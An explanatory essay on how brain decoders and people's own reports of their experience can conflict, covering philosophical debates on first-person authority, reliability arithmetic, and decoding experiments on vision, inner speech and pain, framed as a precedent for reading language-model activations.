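# Neural decoding versus subjective report in cognitive neuroscience as a precedent for AI

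## How a decoder and a person's own report can disagree

Cognitive neuroscientists have two ways to find out what is in a person's mind. They can ask the person, who answers in words or by pressing a button, or they can record her brain activity and infer statistically what she is seeing, feeling or thinking, which is called neural decoding. The two methods usually give the same answer, and that agreement is a large part of why researchers trust decoders. When the two disagree, researchers have to decide which to believe.

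Take a volunteer lying in a scanner. For an hour she looks at gratings, which are plain patterns of parallel stripes, some tilted left and some tilted right, with stretches of blank screen in between. The machine records activity in the visual areas at the back of her brain, and a program learns what that activity looks like in each condition. Then the experimenter leaves the screen blank and asks her to picture a left-tilted grating. The program's output is "left-tilted grating". She says that she tried and that no picture came. (Experiments on mental imagery have produced conflicts of roughly this shape.)

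The scan and her answer together fit three explanations. She may have had a picture and failed to notice it. She may have had no picture, and the program picked up some trace of her effort or of her knowing what she was supposed to imagine. Or she may have had a faint picture but keeps the word "picture" for more vivid ones.

### The terms

The program in this example is a decoder, which infers mental content from internal activity and is usually a trained classifier. Mental content is what a state represents, such as a face, a left-tilted grating or the answer "yes". *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) describes how researchers usually build a decoder. Functional MRI, the most common technique, tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. If each voxel is treated as one dimension, the pattern of activity at a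 given moment is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each point gets a training label, which is the answer the decoder should learn to give for it. A learning algorithm then draws a boundary around the points that share a label. The researchers test the boundary on recordings not used in training, and the decoder's accuracy is the share of those recordings that fall on the correct side.

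Experimenters label a decoder's training data according to the stimulus on the screen, the instruction they gave, or what the subject told them, and this choice affects what the decoder learns. If the labels come from instructions, the decoder learns to distinguish trials where the subject was asked to picture left from trials where she was asked to picture right. Its output is close to what she pictured only if she did as she was asked.

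A report is what the subject says or signals about her own state, including by button presses or eye movements with an agreed meaning. The line between report and decoding is not always clear. Rathkopf and colleagues discuss a brain-imaging scheme for patients whom motor neurone disease has left unable to move. The patient counts backwards to raise activity in a language area, meaning "yes", or imagines a placid lake to let it fall, meaning "no". Rathkopf and colleagues refuse to call this mind reading, because the patient is deliberately using an agreed code. By the same reasoning it is a report, even though a scanner is needed to read it.

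Their definition of mind reading rules out such deliberate signals while researchers are testing the decoder, and it allows the predictive algorithm only neural data as input. It does allow reports during training, so an experiment can meet the definition even if every label in it came from the subject's reports.

Ground truth is a fact about the subject's state that is fixed independently of both the decoder and the report being tested. When the volunteer looks at a grating, the experimenter has something close to ground truth, having put the grating there. Strictly, this establishes only what was on the screen, and what she experienced must still be inferred. When she imagines a grating, the experimenter has nothing comparable. The calibration condition is the setting in which somebody measured the accuracy of the decoder or the report. Here, the experimenter measured the decoder's accuracy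 while the volunteer looked at gratings, then applied it while she imagined them. Researchers call this cross-decoding.

Both methods also exist for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function fitted to text. As it processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can read all of these numbers and train decoders on them, and they can also ask the model a question. The decoder's output and the model's answer can conflict, and the human cases are the obvious place to look for a precedent.

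### Four kinds of case

The volunteer's case is the kind of disagreement that attracts most attention, in which the decoder finds content and the subject denies it. In masking experiments, a standard laboratory version, the experimenter flashes a stimulus and immediately hides it behind a second one, so that the subject cannot consciously identify it. *An Information-Based Approach to Consciousness*, a paper on mental state decoding, reports that information about the stimulus can still be decoded from primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. The natural reading is that this area holds information that does not reach awareness, not that the subjects saw the stimulus and are wrong about it. On that reading the decoder and the denial are both correct, because the first concerns whether the brain carries the information and the second whether the person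 experiences anything. They contradict each other only if we also assume that activity of this sort in this area amounts to experience.

A subject may also report content that the decoder misses. It is reasonable to suspect the decoder in this case, because a voxel is a few millimetres across and pools the activity of a great many neurons, and an hour of recording is not much data. Failing to decode content is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. It would be stronger evidence if the decoder had detected the same content in the same person 990 times out of 1,000.

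Sometimes the decoder and the report both indicate content, but different content. For example, the subject says she is picturing a face and the decoder outputs "house". This doesn't necessarily mean she is picturing a house, because a decoder with only two labels returns one of them even when she is thinking about something else, such as lunch.

Sometimes no report is available because the subject is asleep, an infant, or unable to move. The decoder then has no report to conflict with, but any figure for its accuracy comes from people who could answer. Anyone who applies it to people who cannot answer is assuming that the figure still holds.

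### Whether anyone can be wrong about their own experience

Philosophers argued over this conflict well before anyone could produce it in an experiment. Descartes held that even if a demon deceived him about the entire external world, he could not be wrong that he *seemed* to see, to hear and to be warmed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* separates several claims that later writers conflated. A belief about one's own mind is infallible if it cannot be false, incorrigible if nobody else can have grounds for correcting it, and indubitable if the person herself can have no grounds for rejecting it. A report might therefore be false even though no one is in a position to correct it. Descartes seems also to have accepted self-intimation, which holds that nobody can be in a mental state without knowing it. The volunteer would be a counterexample to self-intimation if she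 had a picture in mind without knowing it, and to infallibility if she believed she had one but did not.

The modern argument developed around the identity theory, the view that sensations are brain processes. J. J. C. Smart, who defended the theory, thought that the authority of first-person reports was a rule of language people had adopted because they had nothing better. Until the science improved, they would normally accept what Smith said about his own experience. Kurt Baier replied in 1962 that no scientific improvement could change this. He argued that if a perfect encephalograph contradicted Smith's introspective report, one could infer that Smith was lying, but never that he was mistaken in thinking he had a pain, "for such a mistake is inconceivable". Smart conceded that no gadget attached to his skull could make him withdraw the statement that he was in pain while he felt a pain.

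A cerebroscope, as Scientific American's *Being John Malkovich* explains, is a fictitious device that reads out the content of somebody's brain, and an autocerebroscope is one that a person uses on her own brain. The Australian materialist David Armstrong and the American psychologist Paul Meehl both reasoned about this kind of brain-reading in the 1960s, Meehl in an essay called *The Compleat Autocerebroscopist*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that a person can learn about her own mind by examining readouts of her brain activity, and that other people can learn about it equally well in the same way. With an autocerebroscope, one person has both the readout and her own introspection, so nobody can explain a conflict between them by supposing that she lied to the experimenter.

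The American philosopher Richard Rorty built his best-known case on this arrangement in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965). He imagines a future in which the same brain process has accompanied pain in every subject, the laws of sensation have long been part of physiology, and doctors relieve pain only by acting directly on the brain. A man called Jones, watching his own encephalograph, sees that the process has occurred but thinks he has no pain. On Baier's view, it would be absurd for Jones even to consider that he is mistaken. Rorty thinks Jones will in fact start to wonder whether he knows what "pain" means.

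Rorty then supposes that the disagreement arises only with burns. When something burns Jones, he behaves like a man in pain and the instrument shows the usual process, but he denies feeling pain. He agrees that he feels *something*, but insists that it is quite unlike what he feels when something sticks or strikes him. Either Jones never learned that "pain" covers burns, or he has a different sensation. Deciding between these would require a public rule, for instance that anyone who denies pain under such conditions has not mastered the word. Such a rule would override Jones's report, but without one nobody can exclude the possibility that he is misusing the word, and other people will feel free to disregard what he says. Rorty concludes that "he cannot be wrong about his pains" is true only of a person who knows what pain is, and that this qualification makes the claim useless.

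His comparison of the two sides matters most for laboratory practice. It is much more likely that Jones misunderstands the word than that the whole psychophysiological theory of his era is wrong. Jones alone therefore gives little reason to doubt the theory, though many people like him would give strong reason to.

*Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?* (Jackson, 1973) still defends the claim that believing oneself to be in pain logically entails being in pain. (Jackson calls this incorrigibility, which is called infallibility above.) Armstrong had argued that a pain and the awareness of it are distinct, as a scanner is distinct from what it scans, so either could occur without the other. Jackson replies that distinct things can still be logically connected, since a husband and his wife are distinct, but nobody can be a husband without having a wife.

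Jackson also considers evidence from brain science. Suppose neurophysiologists know that one brain state goes with believing one is in pain and another goes with being in pain, and they find the first without the second. They would then have strong evidence for the belief and against the pain. Jackson accepts this but denies that it refutes his view, because one can have strong evidence for one proposition and against another even when the first entails the second. He gives the example of a brilliant and cautious mathematician who says that one thesis is a theorem and a second is not, when in fact the second follows from the first. Her word is excellent evidence for each claim, even though the two can't both be true.

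This seems right as logic, but it helps experimenters very little, because reports can be wrong even if Jackson is correct. His thesis is about beliefs, and he distinguishes believing that one is in pain from believing that the word "pain" applies to one's state. A French speaker who knows no English can believe the first without believing the second. Experimenters collect only words and button presses, and a person whose belief is correct may still misunderstand the question, use a private standard for what counts as a picture, or press the wrong button.

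Most philosophers and psychologists reject the view that people are infallible about their own sensations, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that rejection as almost uniform. In a typical counterexample, from Paul Churchland, interrogators press a hot iron to a captured spy's back nineteen times, then secretly substitute an ice cube, and for a moment the spy believes he is in pain. Jackson had already answered an earlier version involving a blindfolded initiate and a red-hot poker. He replied that the ice might really produce a burning sensation for an instant, and that if it did not, the victim believes he is being burned but does not yet have a belief about his sensation. This reply is consistent but may not be credible, and the example can hardly settle the question because the only evidence about that instant is a scream. Some philosophers still defend certainty. In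 *What Certainty Teaches*, Bogardus reverses Baier's argument. He reasons that if he were a complex thing like a brain, his introspection could go wrong, and he could not be certain that he is free of excruciating pain. Since he clearly can be certain of this, he concludes that he is not such a thing.

Rorty later gave a definition that suits experimenters better. In 1970 he called a belief about one's own state incorrigible when no accepted procedure could produce a result that would make it rational to believe the opposite, as Tortoreto (2024) recounts in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*. Such a belief can be false, and it can stop being incorrigible if the community comes to accept a procedure for overruling it.

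Decoding might give others grounds to dispute a person's report of her own experience. On the traditional view, as de Vignemont describes it in *Brainreading of perceptual experiences*, if you report seeing a pink elephant, there may be no elephant, but nobody is entitled to deny that you have the experience of seeing one. This is first-person authority, the presumption that a sincere person's word about her own present state outranks what others say about it. De Vignemont observes that brain imaging might let a scientist know what you are seeing, or even hallucinating, as well as you do, or better. This raises the question of whether you or the scientist has more authority about your mind when the two of you disagree.

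### Two fallible witnesses

If neither the decoder nor the person's report is infallible, arithmetic can partly answer which is right when they disagree, as it can for two witnesses who contradict each other. Suppose both answer the same yes/no question, such as whether the volunteer is picturing a grating. Let *d* be the probability that the decoder is right and *r* the probability that the report is right. Assume that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that each source is equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

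The two can then disagree in only two ways. Either the decoder is right and the report wrong, with probability *d*(1 − *r*), or the report is right and the decoder wrong, with probability *r*(1 − *d*). Given a disagreement, the probability that the decoder is right is the first of these as a share of both:

*d*(1 − *r*) / [*d*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *d*)]

Suppose the decoder is right 78% of the time and the volunteer's reports are right 95% of the time. In a thousand trials they disagree about 248 times. The decoder is right in 39 of those and the volunteer in 209, so when they disagree, the decoder has about a 16% chance of being right. If her reports were right only 60% of the time, there would be 444 disagreements, and the decoder would be right in 312 of them, or about 70%. The same scan and the same denial would then make it more likely that the decoder is right. Baier's position corresponds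 to setting *r*, the reliability of the reports, at 1, in which case even a very accurate decoder is wrong whenever it disagrees with the report.

The 70% also depends on how often people succeed in picturing a grating. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, a decoder output of "yes" is more likely to be wrong, and the 70% drops to about 21%. A single figure for *r* also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A cautious person may almost never claim a picture she lacks but still deny many faint ones, in which case her "no" deserves less trust than her "yes".

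### Where the two accuracies come from

All of this assumes that *d* and *r* are known, but in practice they are hard to determine. Researchers usually measure each against the other, or in a different setting.

When a decoder's labels are the subject's own reports, its published accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with those reports. If the reports are right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, 78% agreement implies a decoder that is right about 81% of the time, so confusing the two figures does little harm. If the reports are right only 60% of the time, a perfect decoder would agree with them on just 60% of trials, because it would disagree with every false one. A decoder that agreed with them on 78% of trials must have learned some of the subject's mistakes along with her correct answers. Its errors would then not be independent of hers, so the earlier calculation would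 not apply, and its high score would partly reflect the mistakes it had learned.

Training the decoder on labels from the stimulus avoids that circularity, but the decoder is then used in a different setting from the one it was trained in. The volunteer's decoder may be right 78% of the time when she looks at gratings, but it could easily be less accurate when she imagines them. If its accuracy fell to 55%, then even if her reports were right only 60% of the time, the decoder would be right in about 45% of the disagreements, and it would be sensible to lean slightly towards her denial.

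Her own accuracy has the same problem, but worse. Anyone can check how well she reports gratings on a screen, and she will probably be close to perfect when they are clear and slow. That is little evidence of how well she reports a faint mental image while looking at a blank screen, because nobody has an independent record of what she imagined. An experimenter could check her reports against the decoder, but would then be using the decoder to decide how far to trust the one source that might have corrected it.

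## Brain-reading experiments that decode what a person sees, hears or says silently

Researchers have tested brain decoders mostly in experiments where they chose what the subject saw or heard, because then they know the right answer. Since 2001, decoders have progressed from distinguishing eight kinds of picture to producing whole sentences. Whether a decoder's output should count against a person's own report depends on how researchers built the decoder and what its output refers to.

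### Building a decoder

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) divide decoding into three stages in *Decoding the Brain*, using the example of a subject who views gratings of two orientations. The experimenters first record a pattern of voxel activity for each trial, which is one showing of a grating. Next they choose which voxels to analyse, for example only those in primary visual cortex (V1). Then they fit a classifier, usually a linear one. A linear classifier multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight, adds the results, and outputs one label if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Fitting means finding weights that give the right label on as many trials as possible.

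A decoder's success on the trials used to fit it proves very little. With 400 voxels and 160 trials, some set of weights will almost always sort every trial correctly, even if the labels are random. Experimenters therefore score a decoder only on held-out trials. They repeat the fitting and testing with a different portion held out each time and average the scores. If the average is reliably above chance, which is 50% for two equally common labels, the patterns for the two gratings differ in some way that the decoder can use.

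A decoder can be reliably above chance and still often be wrong. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes decoders used to identify which of two orientations a macaque was viewing. In one monkey, the decoder for V2, the area next to V1, was right 60% of the time, which was statistically better than chance. If a decoder with that record disagrees with a person who is right 70% of the time, the decoder is probably wrong.

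### Decoding pictures

One early experiment did without a classifier. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, showed six subjects pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless patterns. They split each subject's recordings into two halves. To tell chairs from shoes, they took the average chair pattern from one half and checked whether it correlated better with the chair pattern or with the shoe pattern from the other half. The right category won 96% of these comparisons. (Each comparison involved only two categories, so guessing would have won half of them.)

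Neuroscientists already knew that one patch of cortex responds most strongly to faces and another to places, so decoding might depend on only a few such patches. To test this, Haxby and colleagues repeated each comparison without any voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories. Accuracy fell only to 94%. Even using only the small region that responded most to faces, they could identify what the subject was viewing 83% of the time. They concluded that the cortex represents each kind of object in a pattern spread over a wide area, with weak responses contributing as well as strong ones.

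Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, decoded the tilt of a grating that a person was viewing. Four subjects viewed each of eight orientations 20 to 24 times, and a linear decoder estimated the orientation from activity in 400 voxels in V1 and V2. Its typical error was between 18 and 31 degrees, depending on the subject, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing. Two subjects came back more than a month later, and decoders fitted to the first day's data worked almost as well on the new data.

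Kamitani and Tong's other experiment comes closer to decoding a state of mind. They trained a decoder on single gratings, then showed subjects two overlapping gratings tilted in opposite directions. A coloured spot indicated which grating to attend to, and subjects had to judge small changes in the width of its bars. Although the picture was the same whichever grating they attended to, the decoder identified the attended one on nearly 80% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

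The label here was an instruction, so it was accurate only if the subject followed it. Kamitani and Tong could partly check this, because subjects judged the bars correctly 79% of the time, which would have been hard while attending to the wrong grating. But subjects pressed keys only to report bar width, not which grating stood out to them, so the experiment contains no report of experience that the decoder could have contradicted.

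A classifier can output only the labels its makers trained it on. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, avoided this limit by predicting brain activity from pictures. They showed two subjects 1,750 photographs and, for each voxel, built a model that predicted its response from the position, orientation and fineness of the detail in a picture. They then showed the subjects 120 new photographs, used the models to predict the activity each one should cause, and matched each recording to the photograph whose prediction correlated best with it.

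The method picked the right photograph 92% of the time for one subject and 72% for the other, using recordings averaged over 13 showings. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. With recordings from a single showing, accuracy was 51% and 32%. Both subjects were authors of the paper. When Kay and colleagues enlarged the set to 1,000 photographs, accuracy for the better subject was still 82%. Like a two-label decoder, the method still has to choose from a list.

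### Decoding language

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to reconstruct continuous language from people listening to stories. They trained the decoder on dozens of hours of scans, according to Fierce Network's *UT Austin*. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, an article for the US National Institutes of Health, that a decoder could work only for the person it was trained on, and that training it would need that person's active cooperation.

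Participants could also defeat the decoder. When they silently named and imagined animals while a story played, or told themselves a different story, the decoder could not reproduce the one they were hearing. The sound still reached their ears, so the decoder must have depended on how they processed it. The method is therefore poorly suited to overruling an unwilling subject. This is a further reason not to conclude much from a failure to decode.

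Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal than a scanner. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. All four had lost intelligible speech because of a stroke or ALS, a motor neurone disease. The researchers asked them to say words silently, without trying to move. Three participants then imagined whole sentences on cue while a decoder produced text in real time. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the intended sentence) was 14% to 33% with a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which was tested in two participants.

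Those participants were cooperating, and the researchers knew which sentence each was supposed to be saying. To test whether they could also detect inner speech that nobody had asked for, Kunz and colleagues gave one participant three arrows to memorise and then reproduce with a joystick. They expected the participant to rehearse the arrows as words, such as "up, right, up". A decoder could distinguish the sequences using activity in a speech-related area between memorising and responding. It could not do so with a single arrow, which needs no rehearsal, or when a line drawing showed the same movements. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked the participant to memorise the arrows as words than when they asked for images.

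The inference to inner speech in this experiment is fairly good, but it depended on control tasks and the participant's cooperation in switching strategies as well as on the decoder. The participant also reported being confident of having switched, so a report helped establish what the decoder had picked up.

Decoding from outside the skull is improving too. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) decoded single words from electrical and magnetic recordings of 723 people who were reading or listening. They found that magnetic recordings were easier to decode than electrical ones, reading was easier to decode than listening, and performance kept rising as they added data.

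### Words that the brain signal does not contain

Many recent decoders have two parts. Kamitani's lab in Kyoto describes a "translator", which maps brain activity into the internal code of a neural network, and a "generator", which turns that code into an image, a sound or some other output. When the output is text, the generator is usually a language model, which favours words that tend to go together.

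Suppose a woman silently says "I took the fog for a walk". The brain recording is twice as probable if the fourth word was "fog" as if it was "dog". But given the rest of the sentence, the language model assigns "dog" a thousand times the probability of "fog". Combining the two ratios gives odds of 500 to 1 for "dog", so the decoder outputs "dog" even though the recording favoured "fog".

Adding a language model makes decoders more accurate on average, since people mostly say probable things, but it also makes errors harder to spot. A bad recording tends to produce gibberish without a language model, whereas with a strong one it can produce a fluent, sensible sentence that the person never thought, so fluency is no reason to believe the decoder over the person.

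Decoders first used outside knowledge to reconstruct pictures. *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* describes a decoder that combines models of visual cortex with prior information about what natural images look like and contain. *Brain-CLIPLM* proposes a two-step method for electrical recordings from the scalp, which are too noisy to specify a full sentence. The system recovers a few words that carry the meaning, then reconstructs a sentence around them. The recovered words are presumably better evidence about the person than the grammar that joins them.

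Kunz and colleagues dealt with the problem by weakening the language model. They asked two participants to count shapes of a certain colour in a grid, without telling them how. People usually count silently, so the decoded numbers should rise. An ordinary language model rates "four" as likely after "three" whatever the brain is doing, so the researchers used one that could output only numbers and treated each number independently of its neighbours. The decoded numbers still rose during the trial in both participants, so the rise must have come from the recordings.

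Kunz and colleagues were more cautious about free thought. The decoder produced more words when they asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quote than when they asked them to clear their minds. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. They declined to publish it because they could not tell whether it represented what the participants had been thinking.

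*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to keep the language model's contribution separate. Six subjects watched short videos that other people had captioned. A language model turned each caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Horikawa trained linear decoders to predict those numbers from the subjects' brain activity. To describe a new video, the program starts from a meaningless placeholder word. A second language model proposes replacements and additions, and the program keeps the candidates whose numbers best match those decoded from the brain. It repeats this 100 times. The resulting description identified the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The method also produced descriptions of videos that subjects were only recalling.

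Horikawa tested whether the relations in the descriptions, such as whether a bird was eating a snake or a snake was eating a bird, came from the brain activity or from the language model. Shuffling the words of the finished descriptions made them match the numbers decoded from brain activity less well. This is limited evidence, because the procedure had selected each description for how well it matched those numbers. In a better test, Horikawa retrained the decoders on captions with scrambled word order. The output became incoherent even though the same language model was still proposing the words, so the language model could not have made the descriptions coherent by itself.

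The training captions could still be the source. They were all well-formed sentences, so a decoder trained on them could learn to output numbers typical of well-formed sentences whatever the brain activity contains. The decisive experiment would use pairs of videos in which the same participants swap roles. On the project's website, Horikawa accepts that biases in the model and the data could influence the results, and that tests with contrasting conditions are needed to establish whether the brain represents such combinations.

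### From "decodable" to "represented"

All these experiments show that brain activity differs according to what a person sees, hears or silently says. Researchers often go further and conclude that the activity *represents* that content. This step relies on what Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. By a representation they mean an internal state that plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. They argue that the dictum is false, though they find it stated or implied in the work of many leading researchers.

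There is a reasonable argument for the dictum when the decoder is linear. If the brain stores information in the joint activity of many neurons, other neurons must be able to read it out. On a standard view, they do this by adding up weighted inputs, which is roughly what a linear classifier does with voxels. So if a linear classifier can extract the information, the brain should be able to as well. The argument does not extend to more flexible, nonlinear methods. Kamitani and Tong warned that such a method could extract orientation even if no single voxel preferred any orientation, in which case the success would be due to the algorithm.

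Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is orientation in V1, which is awkward for defenders of the dictum because V1 certainly represents orientation. The neurons that prefer a given orientation sit together in columns too narrow for a scanner to resolve. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* estimates that a typical V1 voxel contains around 40,000 neurons, with all orientations mixed together. Kamitani and Tong suggested that slight irregularities leave each voxel with a weak bias, and that the decoder combines many of these biases. Others have proposed that it relies on a large-scale map across V1, or on activity caused by the edges of the stimulus.

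Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, found neighbouring voxels with opposite preferences inside one small patch. A large-scale map cannot fully explain this, which supports a contribution from fine-grained structure. Twelve years after the original experiment, researchers were still arguing about which signal one of their most reliable decoders was using. Whichever signal it was, the decoder worked from voxels, which no neuron receives as input.

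Decoding accuracy is also a poor guide to where the brain represents something. In a study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a decoder identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5, although V5 is specialised for motion. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but researchers could not decode this from fMRI of the same areas.

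More than one account of the brain may fit a decoding result, even a solid one. Cowell and Cottrell trained a single computer model on six categories of photographs and analysed it as if it were a brain. The results were consistent with both the findings of Haxby and colleagues and a later fMRI study that had seemed to contradict them.

In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of inference from brain activity to a mental process. In a functional inference, the activity is taken to carry out the process. In a predictive inference, it is only a reliable sign of the process, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. Weiskopf argues that decoding studies often support the predictive claim but state the functional one. Classifiers can pick up activity that plays no part in the process. One study, for example, decoded the processing of rewards and penalties from 30% of all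 the voxels in the brain. The settings that make a classifier most accurate can also make its weights harder to interpret biologically. Classifiers also don't distinguish causes from effects. It isn't obvious that these problems should trouble someone who only wants to know whether to believe the decoder or the subject.

To dispute a subject's report, researchers need only a decoder that predicts well, provided its accuracy carries over from the calibration condition. Because of that condition, it still matters whether the decoder reads the activity the brain uses to represent the feature being decoded. If an orientation decoder works by detecting activity at the edges of a grating on a screen, it will fail when the volunteer imagines a grating, unless she imagines the edges too. If researchers know that the decoder reads the activity by which the brain represents orientation, they have some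 reason to trust it with imagined gratings.

### Whether the brain uses the information

A stronger test is whether the information affects what the person does. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Williams and colleagues in which subjects in a scanner had to discriminate between shapes. The researchers could decode the shape's category both from the early visual areas that map the visual field and from lateral occipital cortex, a later area. They then compared correct and incorrect trials. Whether the subject answered correctly made no difference to decoding from the early areas, but in lateral occipital cortex they could decode the category only on correct trials. This suggests that the subject's answer depended on the later area and that some of the information in the early areas never reached it.

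Other researchers have linked decoding to behaviour more closely. Using electrical recordings, Philiastides and Sajda found no significant difference between how their subjects' accuracy and their classifier's accuracy changed with difficulty. Grootswagers and colleagues found that only part of the information they could decode was statistically related to behaviour.

Ritchie and colleagues consider such links valuable but insufficient evidence. The information in a brain area might correlate with information the brain uses without itself being used in that form. For instance, activity in V1 predicts whether a person is experiencing a certain visual illusion. They think this is probably because early processing influences later processing, which then determines what the person does. A convincing case would have to show that the information is in a format the rest of the brain can use.

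The test of use favours decoders that track behaviour, so it tends to select those that agree with what subjects say and do. In the Williams experiment, a decoder reading the early visual areas would often contradict the subject on her incorrect trials, because the right category was still present there. A decoder reading lateral occipital cortex would not, because that area lacked the right category on those trials. The second decoder may be more trustworthy, but it will probably reveal few errors in subjects' reports.

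### What a stimulus label refers to

Even if the brain does use a certain pattern, someone still has to say what the pattern is about, and in most of these experiments researchers take the answer from the label. Haxby and colleagues called a pattern a "house" pattern because they recorded it while houses were on the screen.

This fits content externalism, the philosophical view that the content of a state depends partly on what in the world it tracks or was shaped by. A photograph of one identical twin is of her and not her sister, even if nobody could tell by looking, because she was the one in front of the camera. On a simple externalist theory of the brain, which Ritchie and colleagues trace to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state represents what reliably causes it, provided that the state's function is to carry that information. Stimulus labels assign content in much the same way, but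 usually without the requirement about function.

Any brain state tracks many things at once. A pattern that occurs when a person sees a face also occurs with face-like shapes, and perhaps with two dots above a curved line. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that scientists choose one of these as the pattern's content because it is convenient. On her view, the real explanation consists of the mathematical function that a brain structure computes, the mechanism that computes it, and what the structure's activity varies with. Calling the content "face" is a gloss that helps readers see why the work matters. For content to be more than this, she says, scientists would have to distinguish brain states partly by their content, and something in nature, rather than the scientists' interests, would have to determine what that content is.

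Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts both conditions and argues that some research meets them. His example is Chang and Tsao's study of face recognition in macaques. They described every face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. Each cell they recorded multiplies these numbers by its own set of weights and adds up the results. The cells therefore all compute the same kind of function, and Chang and Tsao tell them apart by whether they respond mainly to shape or mainly to appearance.

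Egan could answer that different weights make for different functions. Heemskerk replies that the mathematics doesn't explain why a cell has the weights it has, and that any explanation has to mention faces. This seems fair, but Egan already accepts that there are facts about what a cell's activity varies with, so Heemskerk also needs a principled way to choose among those facts. He proposes to count as content only what the rest of the brain can decode. A toad catches more food when there are flies about, but if its brain can decode only little black dots, then "fly" is the wrong label for its brain state. If changing the supposed content would make no difference downstream, it is content only for the experimenter. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mostly showed what *they* could decode from the cells, and that whether the macaque's brain does the same needs further testing.

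His restriction is useful when decoder and subject disagree. Suppose a subject in Haxby's scanner mistakes one of the bottles for a vase. The decoder's output is "bottle" and she says she saw a vase. Her report is wrong about the picture, which is what the label records, but it may be right about how the picture looked to her. A decoder with no "vase" label couldn't have shown this difference even if her brain activity contained it.

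Horikawa's descriptions have the same limitation in a more elaborate form. The subjects were Japanese and not native speakers of English, and the descriptions came out in English, in terms that other people had used to caption the videos. Horikawa did find that the descriptions agreed best with the captions that each subject had rated as close to what he or she perceived. So the decoder seems to have captured something of the individual's own view of the video, and the evidence that it did so consists of the subjects' reports. (Researchers who study pain often train decoders on such ratings directly.)

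Experimenters can also separate the effect of a picture from the effect of a person's attention by keeping the picture constant, as Kamitani and Tong did with the overlapping gratings. The subject saw the same stripes whichever grating she attended to, so a difference in the stimulus cannot explain why the decoder's output followed her attention. The decoder had still learned the label "45 degrees" from a grating that the experimenters showed her earlier.

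## Pain and fear: decoders trained on what people say they feel

Pain researchers cannot take their training labels from the stimulus alone, because the same heat can hurt one person and only warm another. They usually ask people how much it hurt and train a decoder on the answers. This decoder tracks something closer to experience than an orientation decoder does, but it is unclear how it could show that one of those answers was wrong.

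### A brain signature of heat pain

*An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known decoder of this kind. The researchers scanned 114 healthy volunteers across four studies while applying heat to the left forearm. In the first study, 20 people rated the heat on a nine-point scale. The researchers set four temperatures for each person, one that felt warm but not painful and three that hurt to different degrees. They then fitted a linear decoder to predict the rating from activity in brain areas that earlier research had linked to pain. Its predictions for people left out of the fitting were off by about one point on average.

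With a cut-off added, this "signature" could also distinguish painful heat from warmth. It correctly classified 95% of painful conditions (its sensitivity) and 95% of painless ones (its specificity). In a second study, with 33 new people and a different scanner, both figures were 93%, although the researchers had to reset the cut-off for the new scanner.

The signature tracks more than skin temperature, although a decoder could do this well by tracking temperature alone. In the second study, it predicted how much painful heat hurt even after Wager and colleagues controlled for temperature. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, a later paper on the same signature, notes that it follows reported pain more closely than it follows the stimulus, in both timing and intensity. In the fourth study, remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, roughly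 halved the signature's response, whether or not the volunteers knew they were receiving it.

The third study was a harder test, with 40 volunteers who had recently been through a break-up and still felt intensely rejected. In the scanner, they looked at a photograph of their former partner. With the original cut-off, the signature misclassified the photograph as physical pain in 27% of them and non-painful warmth as pain in 22%. It was much more accurate when it only had to pick the more painful of two recordings from the same person, choosing painful heat over the photograph 95% of the time. But a doctor assessing a patient's back pain usually has no pain-free recording of that patient for comparison.

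The signature also distinguished strong warmth from mild warmth, though neither hurt, so it partly reflects how intense a sensation is. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* tested it on 18 studies, six that caused pain and twelve that involved unpleasant emotion or mental effort. It detected 73% of the painful cases (sensitivity) and correctly classified 92% of the others as not painful (specificity). Wager and colleagues said that the signature was not ready for clinical use and could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain.

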